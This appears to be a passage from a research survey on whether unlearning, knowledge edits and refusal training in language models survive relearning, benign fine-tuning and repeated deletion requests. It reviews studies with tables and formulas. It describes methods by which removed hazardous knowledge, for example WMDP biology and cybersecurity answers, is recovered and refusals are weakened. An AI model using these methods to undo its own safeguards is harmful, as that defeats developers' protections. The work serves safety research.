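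When the facts had been taught by fine-tuning, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed below 35%. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model answered nearly everything correctly, so retraining recovered little. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, as the work on counting models had suggested. A fact from pretraining has probably also been in the weights for longer and become tied to more of what the model knows. The hard case with frozen layers gives their view some support. Retraining did recover birth years that were only hidden in that case, so its failure to recover them here more likely means that they were gone.

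This result comes from one dataset, though, and it was sensitive to a few duplicate names. In an earlier version, those names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and retraining no longer recovered the information. They leave open how well the difference between pretrained and fine-tuned facts would hold in other settings, and recommend that anyone who claims to remove knowledge test on facts from pretraining.

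TOFU, with its 200 invented authors, is on the easier side of this divide, so an unlearning method that leaves its facts recoverable has failed under favourable conditions. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that several methods leave them recoverable. The group, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on facts about the TOFU authors and tested six unlearning methods on that model. Two of the methods do not change the weights. ICUL places examples in the prompt, including a false answer to the question, and SPUL puts a short sequence of trained vectors before the prompt. The other four are NPO, a simplified version called SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which penalises the true answer and also rewards plausible alternatives.

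The standard TOFU score, forget quality, compares the corrected model with one never trained on the forgotten authors. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Gupta and colleagues then tested the four methods that change the weights by asking 40 questions about two forgotten authors in eight different styles. A second model reworded the questions that failed to draw out an answer, and a third scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it contained. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

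| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors forgotten | Forget quality, 20 authors forgotten | Replies that leaked, 2 authors forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not tested |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO can score 0.999 on forget quality and still leak three times out of four, partly because of what forget quality measures. It is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the two models' truth ratios, which depend on the probabilities they give to prepared true and false answers. The test does not use the text the model writes. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, which is not hard to achieve with 40 questions.

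The leakage figures also have problems. In the example Gupta and colleagues use to illustrate the gap, SimNPO's model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model that had never heard of him could have guessed. The judge also counted some plausible but wrong answers as leaks. One model said that the same author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge called this a clear leak. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. Of the other three, the judge had wrongly marked two as leaks and missed one real leak.

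The most important missing figure is the leakage score of a model that never learned about these authors. That score may be well above zero, because the test uses repeated attempts, a threshold of 0.2 and a judge that favors plausible answers. If it were 60%, NPO's score of 72.8% would be about halfway between the scores of a model that had learned about the authors and one that never had. If it were zero, NPO would have closed about a sixth of that gap. Some replies are still hard to explain by guessing. After NPO, a model repeated almost the exact sentence it had learned about another author, whose father's art and mother's sociology had supposedly shaped his style. After AltPO, a model correctly said that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt.

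How much leaked depended heavily on the form of the questions. Multiple-choice questions produced the fewest leaks, in 45% to 70% of replies depending on the method, while text completion produced leaks in 95% of replies after RMU. Translating the questions into seven languages, without the other pressure, produced leaks in 33 of 1,116 replies, but the researchers counted those leaks by shared wording, so this rate is not comparable with the others. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, distinguishes information that looks forgotten from information that resists recovery. The study supports that distinction, though its exact percentages are less reliable. Like Deeb and Roger's study, it found that facts learned by fine-tuning came back more readily after RMU than after the other methods tested for recovery.

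### When a whole model seems to forget

Xu and colleagues approach the question from the damage that unlearning does and how much of it one can repair. They compare accuracy before unlearning, after it, and again after a short period of relearning. Let θ₀, θ_u and θ_r be the weights at these three points and E(θ, S) the accuracy on a set of text S. The two quantities of interest are

Δ_u(S) = E(θ₀, S) − E(θ_u, S) and Δ_r(S) = E(θ₀, S) − E(θ_r, S).

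Forgetting is catastrophic if Δ_u is large for the retain set as well as the forget set. It is reversible if Δ_r for the forget set is close to zero, which means relearning has undone the loss. A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. Xu and colleagues never found this in their main experiments.

Forgetting was shallow after a single deletion request. Yi-6B originally scored 78.9% on the forget set, and one pass of relearning brought it back to about 77% for two of the six methods: gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and training on random labels. A run of 100 requests with gradient ascent had larger effects, shown here for two learning rates.

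| | Original | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, lower rate | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Retain set, lower rate | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Forget set, six times higher rate | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Retain set, six times higher rate | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The recovery on the forget set is weak evidence that the model had kept the facts, because the relearning data was the forget set itself. In several runs the model ended above its original accuracy, at up to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had sharpened the relevant features, but an extra round of training on the same text would be a simpler explanation. The retain set is better evidence. At the lower rate, accuracy on it returned from 6.2% to 65.0%, although the relearning data contained none of that text. Unlearning had therefore disrupted something the model needed for both sets, rather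 than erasing the retained texts one by one, and relearning the forget set repaired it. At the higher rate the same relearning achieved almost nothing, which fits the finding on compiled counting models that fine-tuning can destroy an ability if the rate is high enough.

A developer could not have told from accuracy after unlearning which of these two models could recover, since 9.1% and 0.0% both suggest a ruined model. The difference was visible in their activations. Xu and colleagues plotted each layer's activations along the two main directions of variation in the original model and measured how far each layer had moved. At the lower learning rate, the average distance was about 12 after unlearning and fell to about 1 after relearning. At the higher rate, it was about 133 and stayed above 100. The measure seems useful for telling a disrupted model from a destroyed one, but it is much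 too coarse for judging whether a particular fact is gone, because deleting Corsetti's birthplace would hardly move a whole layer's average.

Xu and colleagues did find one candidate for real, targeted forgetting. It combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a method that changes only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on part of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. A stronger version lowered accuracy to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text, which can undo weaker corrections, raised it to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but they did not test it by retraining on the forget set. In their other experiments, retraining on as little as a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance. The method also lowered accuracy on the retain set by 10 to 14 points, so it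 harmed knowledge the model was meant to keep.

Older research on neural networks and animals describes similar recoveries. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski trained a small network to link written words with their meanings, damaged its connections, and retrained it on some of the words. Its performance on the other words improved too, because the words shared connections. This resembles what happens when retraining on T restores V, except that their damage was random, while an unlearning algorithm changes the weights in a specific direction. Animals show a similar effect after extinction, in which a rat that has learned to fear a tone followed by a shock gradually stops freezing as the tone is repeated without the shock. The fear can return when the rat hears the tone in a different place. The psychologist Mark Bouton argues that extinction adds new learning tied to its context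 and leaves much of the original learning intact. A model that answers a reworded question after unlearning behaves somewhat like the rat. However, the rat's fear can also return simply with time, which is called spontaneous recovery, whereas a model's weights do not change while it sits unused. Neither parallel shows that knowledge must survive unlearning in a language model, since that depends on what the algorithm did to the weights.

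### Broken retrieval

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for what keeps a model from using facts it may still hold after unlearning. They took Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, chose ten concepts that each model knew well, and trained the models to forget them with gradient difference or direct preference optimization. They then restored the unlearned models one component at a time, in two ways. Activation patching runs the unlearned model on a question but replaces some of its activations with those of the original model on the same question. Parameter restoration puts back some of the original weights. If the answer returns, the restored component was part of what unlearning had disrupted.

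Both techniques can mislead, because restoring an original weight may also restore the deleted fact, and activations copied from the original model may already contain the answer. To show that the fact survived, the experiment must revive it by repairing only the parts that look it up, while the parts that store it stay as the correction left them. Hong and colleagues conclude that this is roughly the case, and that the methods change how the model retrieves its knowledge without erasing what the weights hold. In the terms of the toxicity studies, the vectors remain, but the signals that should activate them no longer reach them. The model uses the same retrieval machinery for other subjects, which would also explain why Hong and colleagues found side effects on unrelated knowledge.

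In a larger comparison from November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, fellows at the AI company Anthropic, tested 23 published models that had undergone unlearning, using the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the models scored close to guessing on the standard version of the test and kept their general performance. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the original model had got right. A model with no relevant knowledge should rank the correct answer first for about a quarter of those questions, or somewhat more if the wording of the options gives the answer away.

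In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to text about cybersecurity than before unlearning, but still responded weakly to other text. The resulting noise disrupted the calculation of the answer. RMU's loss rewards this kind of disturbance. With gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods, the model instead seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end, and the damage also spread to ordinary text. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen ones had almost no effect. Restoring neurons may put deleted facts back rather than uncover facts the model still held, but a few neurons have little room for the answers to hundreds of questions.

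Nine of the 23 models failed this test of retention, but that alone does not show that they had lost the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap doubt that a method that really deleted it would do well on current benchmarks. Knowledge of how to attack computers is probably entangled with knowledge of how to run and defend them, so deleting it would also lower the scores that an unlearning method is supposed to leave unchanged.

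## Do corrections survive further training?

Deeb and Roger retrained their models to see which facts would come back, but further training often weakens corrections even when nobody intends it to. This can happen when a bank fine-tunes an open model on customer-service transcripts, or when a publisher fine-tunes one on worked mathematics problems. How much a correction weakens depends on the kind of correction and, especially for refusals, on how researchers measure it.

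### Refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer could weaken its safeguards by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses on average. Other researchers soon found the same effect after training a Llama-2 chat model on school mathematics.

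Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how repeatable such measurements are. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from either the Dolly or the Alpaca dataset, excluding all questions about safety. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave every saved model the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark and counted how many it fulfilled.

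The share rose substantially in every case, but chance affected the size of the rise. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. The same model could rebuke a user for requesting racist abuse on one attempt and write the abuse on the next. Llama also fulfilled more requests at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, but temperature had no clear effect on Mistral. If a study trains each model only once and finds that a new method makes it a few points safer, the difference may be due to chance.

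To separate the effect of new content from that of training itself, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. This raised harmfulness far less, and one pass through the Dolly answers even made the model safer.

However, it is unclear how often these models refused requests before the further training. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained versions, which never went through chat training. A pretrained model often fails to fulfil a request because it rambles instead of answering. Training on Dolly or Alpaca would teach such a model to follow instructions, including unsafe ones, while training on its own rambling replies would not. If the researchers used the pretrained versions, their results may mostly show models learning to answer rather than losing a tendency to refuse.

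Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's online service, and it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests afterwards. OpenAI probably applies its own safeguards during or after fine-tuning, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of the training itself.

A year later, three of the same researchers returned to the question with models that had definitely had chat training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models on Alpaca and on four tasks with checkable answers: school mathematics, two sets of science questions, and yes/no questions about a text. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions and used another model, Llama Guard,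 to assess the replies.

They also tried SafeLoRA, a variant designed to protect refusals. It uses the difference in weights between a chat model and its pretrained version to estimate what safety training changed. If a new weight update aligns poorly with the directions of that difference, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along them. The results below are for training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the version of each model that was most accurate at mathematics.

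| Model | Harmful replies before | After LoRA | After SafeLoRA | Mathematics accuracy before | After LoRA | After SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 7.2% | 9.7% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 45.9% | 68.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.9% | 57.7% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 44.4% | 76.8% | 81.6% |

Ordinary LoRA made three of the models slightly more harmful and made Qwen 4B much safer. SafeLoRA did better than LoRA on safety in all four, with little or no loss of accuracy in mathematics. It did worse on one of the science sets, where Llama 1B lost 8 points of accuracy and the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Qwen 8B gave harmful replies 9.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% under ordinary LoRA. These results cover one protective method on four small models, so they do not show whether such methods work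 in general.

The choice of test could reverse the conclusion. After training on mathematics, Llama 8B was well below its original harmfulness on SORRY-Bench but above it on another set of harmful prompts. As Llama 1B trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard rated it less harmful, while a judge that counts fulfilled requests rated it more compliant. Some of the most alarming numbers probably come from mistakes by the judge. Training on multiple-choice science questions taught the Qwen models to answer almost everything with a single letter, even a request for something dangerous. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, and Qwen 4B appeared to give harmful replies 48.7% of the time.

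Harmfulness also depended on the length of training, generally rising during the first two passes through the data and then falling. After five passes, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as they had been at the start. Developers usually keep the most accurate version, which tended to be the last, so a test after a single pass can overstate the danger.

Fine-tuning does sometimes weaken refusals in properly trained chat models. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two such models on 3,000 randomly chosen Dolly examples. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The effect Qi and colleagues described is therefore real, but fine-tuning doesn't always cause it.

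### Edited facts

Edits are easier to check than refusals because each edit has one intended answer. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) made between 100 and 10,000 edits to several models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions, and checked which edits still worked. They tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning.

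Most combinations lost edits, but how many they lost varied widely. On zsRE, a benchmark that requires the model to produce the new answer, fine-tuning all the weights cut the success rate by an average of 74% in Llama 2 and 4.5% in GPT-J. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's larger weight matrices make its edits more robust, but by their figures those matrices are only 14% larger, which seems too little to explain the gap.

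The editing method mattered as well. MEMIT calculates a change to several layers that produces the new facts while disturbing existing knowledge as little as possible. AlphaEdit is stricter about existing knowledge. Let W be the weights of a layer, and let the columns of K₀ be the signals that reach this layer when the model recalls facts it should keep. AlphaEdit permits only those changes Δ for which

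ΔK₀ = 0, so that (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀.

The layer then gives the same output as before for all those facts. The directions in which it can change without affecting them form a null space.

AlphaEdit's edits usually decayed more than MEMIT's. With 100 edits in Llama 2, LoRA training lowered the success rate from 86.0% to 76.3% for MEMIT and from 93.3% to 58.0% for AlphaEdit. Cheng and colleagues think this may be because AlphaEdit places its edits in the null space, a set of directions that the model's existing knowledge doesn't depend on. Later training can overwrite these directions without making the model worse at anything the training measures. But if they also had no effect on the new task, there would be no reason for training to change them, so the explanation is incomplete. Perhaps the new task uses directions that K₀ left free, or changes in other layers alter the signal that should trigger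 the edit.

Some of the difference between AlphaEdit and MEMIT in Llama 2 arises because many of MEMIT's edits had already failed before fine-tuning. With 1,000 edits, MEMIT's success rate was only 51.4% before fine-tuning and 46.5% after LoRA, while AlphaEdit's fell from 93.2% to 50.5%. In GPT-J, where both methods started above 99%, both lost 14.6 points with 1,000 edits, so AlphaEdit's edits are not always more fragile.

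When fine-tuning removes an edit, the old answer does not necessarily return. One edit changed a model's answer about where the French engraver Laurent Cars had worked from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the answer was London. Edits tended to last when the new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano", and were more likely to disappear when it was rarer, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. Editing shifted the activations slightly, mostly from the edited layers onward. Fine-tuning shifted them much further across the whole network, in a direction almost unrelated to the edit. This suggests that the old answer may not return because fine-tuning overwhelms edits more than it reverses them.

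Training only the layers that an edit left unchanged may not protect the edit. Cheng and colleagues report that this did more damage to edits than training all layers. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, the edit success rate was 90.55% after training all layers, 60.30% after training only the unedited ones, and 57.80% after training only the edited ones. They reason that training fewer layers forces bigger changes in each, which disrupts an edit that relies on many layers working together.

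This surprising result may come from a mix-up in the data. The success rates given for training all of Llama 2's layers, 98.00% with 100 edits and 90.55% with 1,000, are identical to the paper's results for GPT2-XL. Elsewhere, the paper lists the Llama 2 rates as 61.00% and 56.90%. If those figures are correct, training all layers removed the most edits and training only the unedited layers removed the fewest, as one would expect. Either way, freezing the edited layers protected the edits poorly, since the success rate still fell from 100% to 60.30%.

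### Unlearned knowledge

Later training weakens refusals and edits, and it can also bring back unlearned knowledge. In a small, informal experiment, a researcher took six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each of which had unlearned the biology part of WMDP by a different method, and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The original model answered 73.2% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The RMU version scored 28.1% before the mathematics training and 69.5% after it. A variant of RMU rose from 34.0% to 57.8%, and an NPO version rose from 26.8% to 49.3%. The general MMLU score of all three fell by 2 to 6 points, so the gains did not come from a broad improvement.

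The other three versions also improved, but their results are harder to interpret. The version trained to reply that it doesn't know gained only 5 points. The gradient difference version gained 28, but its MMLU score rose by 30, which suggests that mathematics training had repaired a badly damaged model. The third, a variant of NPO, gained 17 points. The researcher therefore counted five recoveries out of six. That count is generous, because the NPO version and its variant both wrote incoherent text, and their higher scores may mean only that a different option had become the most likely one.

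A correct choice among four options is weak evidence that knowledge has returned. In a related experiment, the researcher recovered answers from the two RMU versions by intervening on their activations, then read a sample of the models' explanations. The reasoning supported only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern. But the reasoning held up only 60% to 63% of the time even on questions the models had answered correctly all along, so faulty reasoning was already common before the recovery.

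Unlearning is itself further training, and it can damage an earlier correction. In one experiment, the original Llama refused 98% of harmful requests, while the version trained to say it didn't know refused none. A developer who uses this method to remove knowledge of dangerous biology may therefore end up with a model that helps with other dangerous requests.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that when further training brings back forgotten material, similar sentence form matters more than similar topic. They used a Llama-2 chat model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors and then unlearned ten of them, and tested whether it could give those ten authors' full names. They then retrained it either on questions covering other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces, or on questions that asked for different authors' full names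 in almost the same words as the test.

They measured the similarity of two sentences s₁ and s₂ as

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and |s| is the length of a sentence. The questions about other authors' names scored 0.45 on average against the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on facts about the forgotten authors restored none of their names, while retraining on other authors' names brought them back after a few updates.

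The comparison may slightly understate the effect of topic. The questions about the forgotten authors give a name and ask for a birthplace, whereas the test gives a birthplace and asks for a name, and language models are often bad at reversing a learned fact. Still, as in Deeb and Roger's test, the names the model recovered must have survived unlearning.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the result to stock phrases in the answers. Almost every answer to a name question begins with something like "The full name of the author is", so unlearning suppresses those words more than the name that follows. Training on similar answers restores the phrase, and the name comes back with it. To test this, they reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 unlearning steps, the names stayed suppressed even when the model trained on the similar questions. Methods that taught the model to refuse,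 such as direct preference optimization, were much more vulnerable to this retraining than the unlearning methods.

The evidence from other material is weaker. Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that closely related text restores the most knowledge, but its sets of text differed in size, so some models received more training than others. When Yoon and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, most of the advantage disappeared. Meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge of the Harry Potter books as passages about Harry did. But the average similarity scores in BLUR all lie between about 0.18 and 0.23, which is a narrow range to explain much. School mathematics problems also don't look much like multiple-choice questions on biology. Sentence form probably matters most when the forget set repeats a few rigid phrases, as TOFU does.

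### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation for why corrections fade. They argue that a model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour because it learned that behaviour from far more data. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, so it benefits most from fitting the largest body of text. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller set used for alignment, and D₃ a small amount of new data. Write |D| for the size of a dataset and γ₁ and γ₂ for measures of how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂. The main theorem is

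dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl ), where l = |D₃|/|D₂| and k = |D₁|/|D₂|.

Θ means the two sides have the same order of magnitude. As new data arrives, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, where k is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. If the pretraining set is 100,000 times larger, the fit to the alignment data should change roughly 100,000 times as fast.

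Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, both carry the same force, but the softer spring stretches more. In their version of Hooke's law,

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL(P_model ‖ P_Dᵢ),

the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness, and the stretch is the change in the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of text is from that of the dataset. Alignment is the soft spring.

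The theorem simplifies by assuming that the datasets are independent, that the frequencies of responses within each follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses account for most of the total, and that the model captures the beginnings of responses perfectly up to a certain length. Ji and colleagues regard the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical weakness. A more serious problem may be that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another and don't usually repeat the pretraining data during fine-tuning. The most recent data can then have more influence than its size suggests.

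Two sets of experiments support the idea that models resist alignment. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points. They then trained later versions on text written by earlier ones, and the reverse. Training backward, toward an earlier version, gave a lower training loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, for example, the loss was 0.159 going from the second version back to the first and 0.202 going forward. But the two directions used different texts, so the loss may be lower partly because the earlier models wrote more predictable text.

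Researchers tested for rebound by training Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe conversations, then on a smaller number of negative or unsafe examples. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples started better, declined faster, and ended worse. The decline then slowed, which is consistent with the models approaching their pretrained behaviour. The rebound was also stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

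The effect of pretraining data fits the formula well. The effect of positive training is harder to reconcile with it, because the formula implies that a larger alignment set should make the correction harder to undo. Ji and colleagues attribute the faster decline to the model's greater distance from its pretrained behaviour. They deliberately trained against the earlier correction, so these experiments do not show what happens after harmless training on mathematics or customer service.

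### The first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues gave a narrower explanation for why refusals are weak, arguing that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Once an answer has begun with "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a model without safety training will usually continue with a refusal. Safety training can therefore lower the loss a great deal by making such openings more likely, without changing much of what comes later. Further training that alters how answers begin could then weaken refusals, even if the training data contains nothing harmful. The stock phrases in TOFU are similar, because changing the start of an answer there also controls whether the rest appears.

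If elasticity is the main cause, a fine-tuned model should move back towards its pretrained version, and how far it moves should depend largely on the relative sizes of the datasets. If the opening tokens matter most, the form of the new answers should make a large difference. Training on one-word answers could do more damage than training on as many long explanations, and refusals should survive if training leaves the opening tokens alone.

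Bach and colleagues tested elasticity by training models on different parts of Dolly, a harmless dataset. They calculated the size of each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly that example would change the weights. They then trained models on the 20% of examples with the largest gradients, the 20% nearest the median, or a random 20%. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 18.4% of harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B with 15.1%. After training on the examples nearest the median, the rates were 5.8% and 4.9%.

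Training on the examples with large gradients also moved both models towards their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. Qwen's KL divergence from its pretrained version was 0.14 after training on these examples and 0.18 after training on the middle group. Its divergence from the original chat model was 0.25 and 0.17, respectively. Llama moved only a small part of the way back and remained much closer to its chat version (a divergence of 0.14) than to its pretrained version (0.51).

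Bach and colleagues also checked whether individual large gradients pointed towards the pretrained weights. They found a modest relationship in parts of the last layer, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, and none in the middle layers. They call this preliminary support for elasticity.

This experiment also fits the explanation based on opening tokens. Examples with large gradients were typically short-answer tasks, such as classification, where the chat model would have written much more than the dataset's answer. When that answer is only a word or two long, almost all of the training is on the opening tokens. But Bach and colleagues measured the gradient of each example as a whole, so their comparison can't show which tokens caused the damage.

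Other results from 2026 fit elasticity less well. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that only their smallest model, Llama 1B, became more harmful on average, whereas Ji and colleagues found the strongest rebound in larger models. Safety also often recovered as training on the harmless task continued, which would not be expected if models were steadily returning to their pretrained behaviour. The comparison is indirect because the rebound experiments used unsafe or negative data rather than a harmless task.

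The clearest problem for elasticity comes from the experiment meant to support it. Bach and colleagues used 3,000 examples from the same collection each time, so the dataset sizes in the formula were nearly identical, yet harmful requests to Qwen succeeded between 5.8% and 18.4% of the time, depending on which examples were chosen. The choice also mattered over longer training. After four tasks in a row, harmful requests succeeded 16.6% of the time with an ordinarily trained Qwen3-4B, 11.8% with randomly selected examples, and 6.0% when training favoured examples with medium-sized gradients.

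## What happens when corrections are repeated many times?

A company that lets its users ask for deletion will have to correct its model for as long as the model is in use. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, warn that most methods lose some utility with every request and that these losses build up. In their example, each request costs 3% of the utility that is left. After 20 requests the model has

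0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

of its original utility, so it has lost about 45%. If each request cost 1%, about 82% would remain. Ren and colleagues expect a real service to receive far more than 20 requests. After 100, the same calculation leaves 5% of the utility at the higher rate and 37% at the lower one.

The calculation assumes that every request removes the same share of what remains. Experiments on sequential unlearning, in which a model handles deletion requests one after another, rarely show this steady decline. Later requests do much more damage than the first with several common methods, but very little with some newer ones.

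### Losses that grow

In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the small open model Phi-1.5 forget 20 of TOFU's invented authors in five requests of four authors each. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) ran five requests of two authors each on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both groups also trained on a retain set and measured utility on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. The table shows the share of the original utility score that remained after each request. ALKN is Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own method.

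| Model and method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 3% loss (calculation) | 97% | 94% | 91% | 89% | 86% |
| Phi-1.5, gradient difference | 91% | 85% | 67% | 43% | 16% |
| Phi-1.5, NPO | 92% | 85% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| Phi-1.5, ALKN | 98% | 93% | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NPO | 99% | 96% | 89% | 82% | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SimNPO | 92% | 92% | 85% | 84% | 83% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusal training | 95% | 61% | 4% | 3% | 8% |

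The NPO results for Phi-1.5 are the most informative, because the amount of forgetting hardly changed between requests. After each of the first four requests, the model's answers contained between 35% and 39% of the wording of the true answers, close to the 35% that the researchers count as sufficient forgetting. These requests reduced the model's remaining utility by 8%, 7%, 15% and 19%. The fifth caused slightly more forgetting and reduced remaining utility by 40%. If every request had reduced it by 8%, as the first did, the model would have kept 66% of its original utility instead of 35%.

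The utility score fell almost to zero under refusal training partly because it is a harmonic mean, which is close to zero whenever any one component is. A model that answers "I don't know" to harmless questions would therefore score about as badly as one that writes nonsense. This model had probably stopped answering rather than lost its command of language, since after the third request it could still predict 64% of the tokens in the forgotten answers when given the preceding words, although any fluent model would get some of those right.

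### Why a later deletion can cost more

Wuerkaixi and colleagues distinguish two ways repetition could do harm. In what they call accumulative decline, each deletion does its own damage and the damage adds up. In cascading degradation, earlier deletions also make later ones more harmful.

They tested for the second effect by running NPO on five TOFU requests in two ways. One model handled all five in sequence, while a separate copy of the original model handled each request. They matched the amount of forgetting in the two cases. If the damage only added up, a request would harm the model about equally either way. But requests did more damage in the sequence, and the damage grew as the sequence went on.

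The likely reason is that the sequential model had already forgotten part of the material before the request to delete it arrived. It gave the answers in later requests much lower probabilities than the original model did, but the training treated them as if they were still intact. In a simple model with two possible labels, gradient ascent moves the weights by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. At p = 0.9 the factor is 0.1, but if an earlier request on similar data has already lowered p to 0.5, the factor is 0.5 and each step is five times as large. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove for this kind of model that, when two datasets are similar enough, deleting one makes the weights move further during the deletion of the other. The extra movement is at least TC√n, where T is the number of training steps, n is the number of examples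 and C is a constant that depends on the data.

NPO should be less affected, because its steps shrink as a passage becomes less likely than it was in the reference model. But if a developer uses the latest corrected model as the reference for each new request, the ratio r starts at 1 again, and NPO takes full-sized steps against text that the model has already partly unlearned.

ALKN is designed to avoid the problem by adjusting how strongly it suppresses text. It trains a copy of the model to predict the forget set better, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the model. It sets a lower training target for text the model has partly forgotten, and steers each request towards weights that earlier requests did not change. Without the lower targets, Phi-1.5 kept 64% of its utility after five requests, compared with 87% with them. It also forgot more, as its answers contained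 23% of the true wording instead of 33%, so part of the benefit of the lower targets came from stopping earlier. Stopping earlier is reasonable here, since 23% and 33% are both below the 35% threshold.

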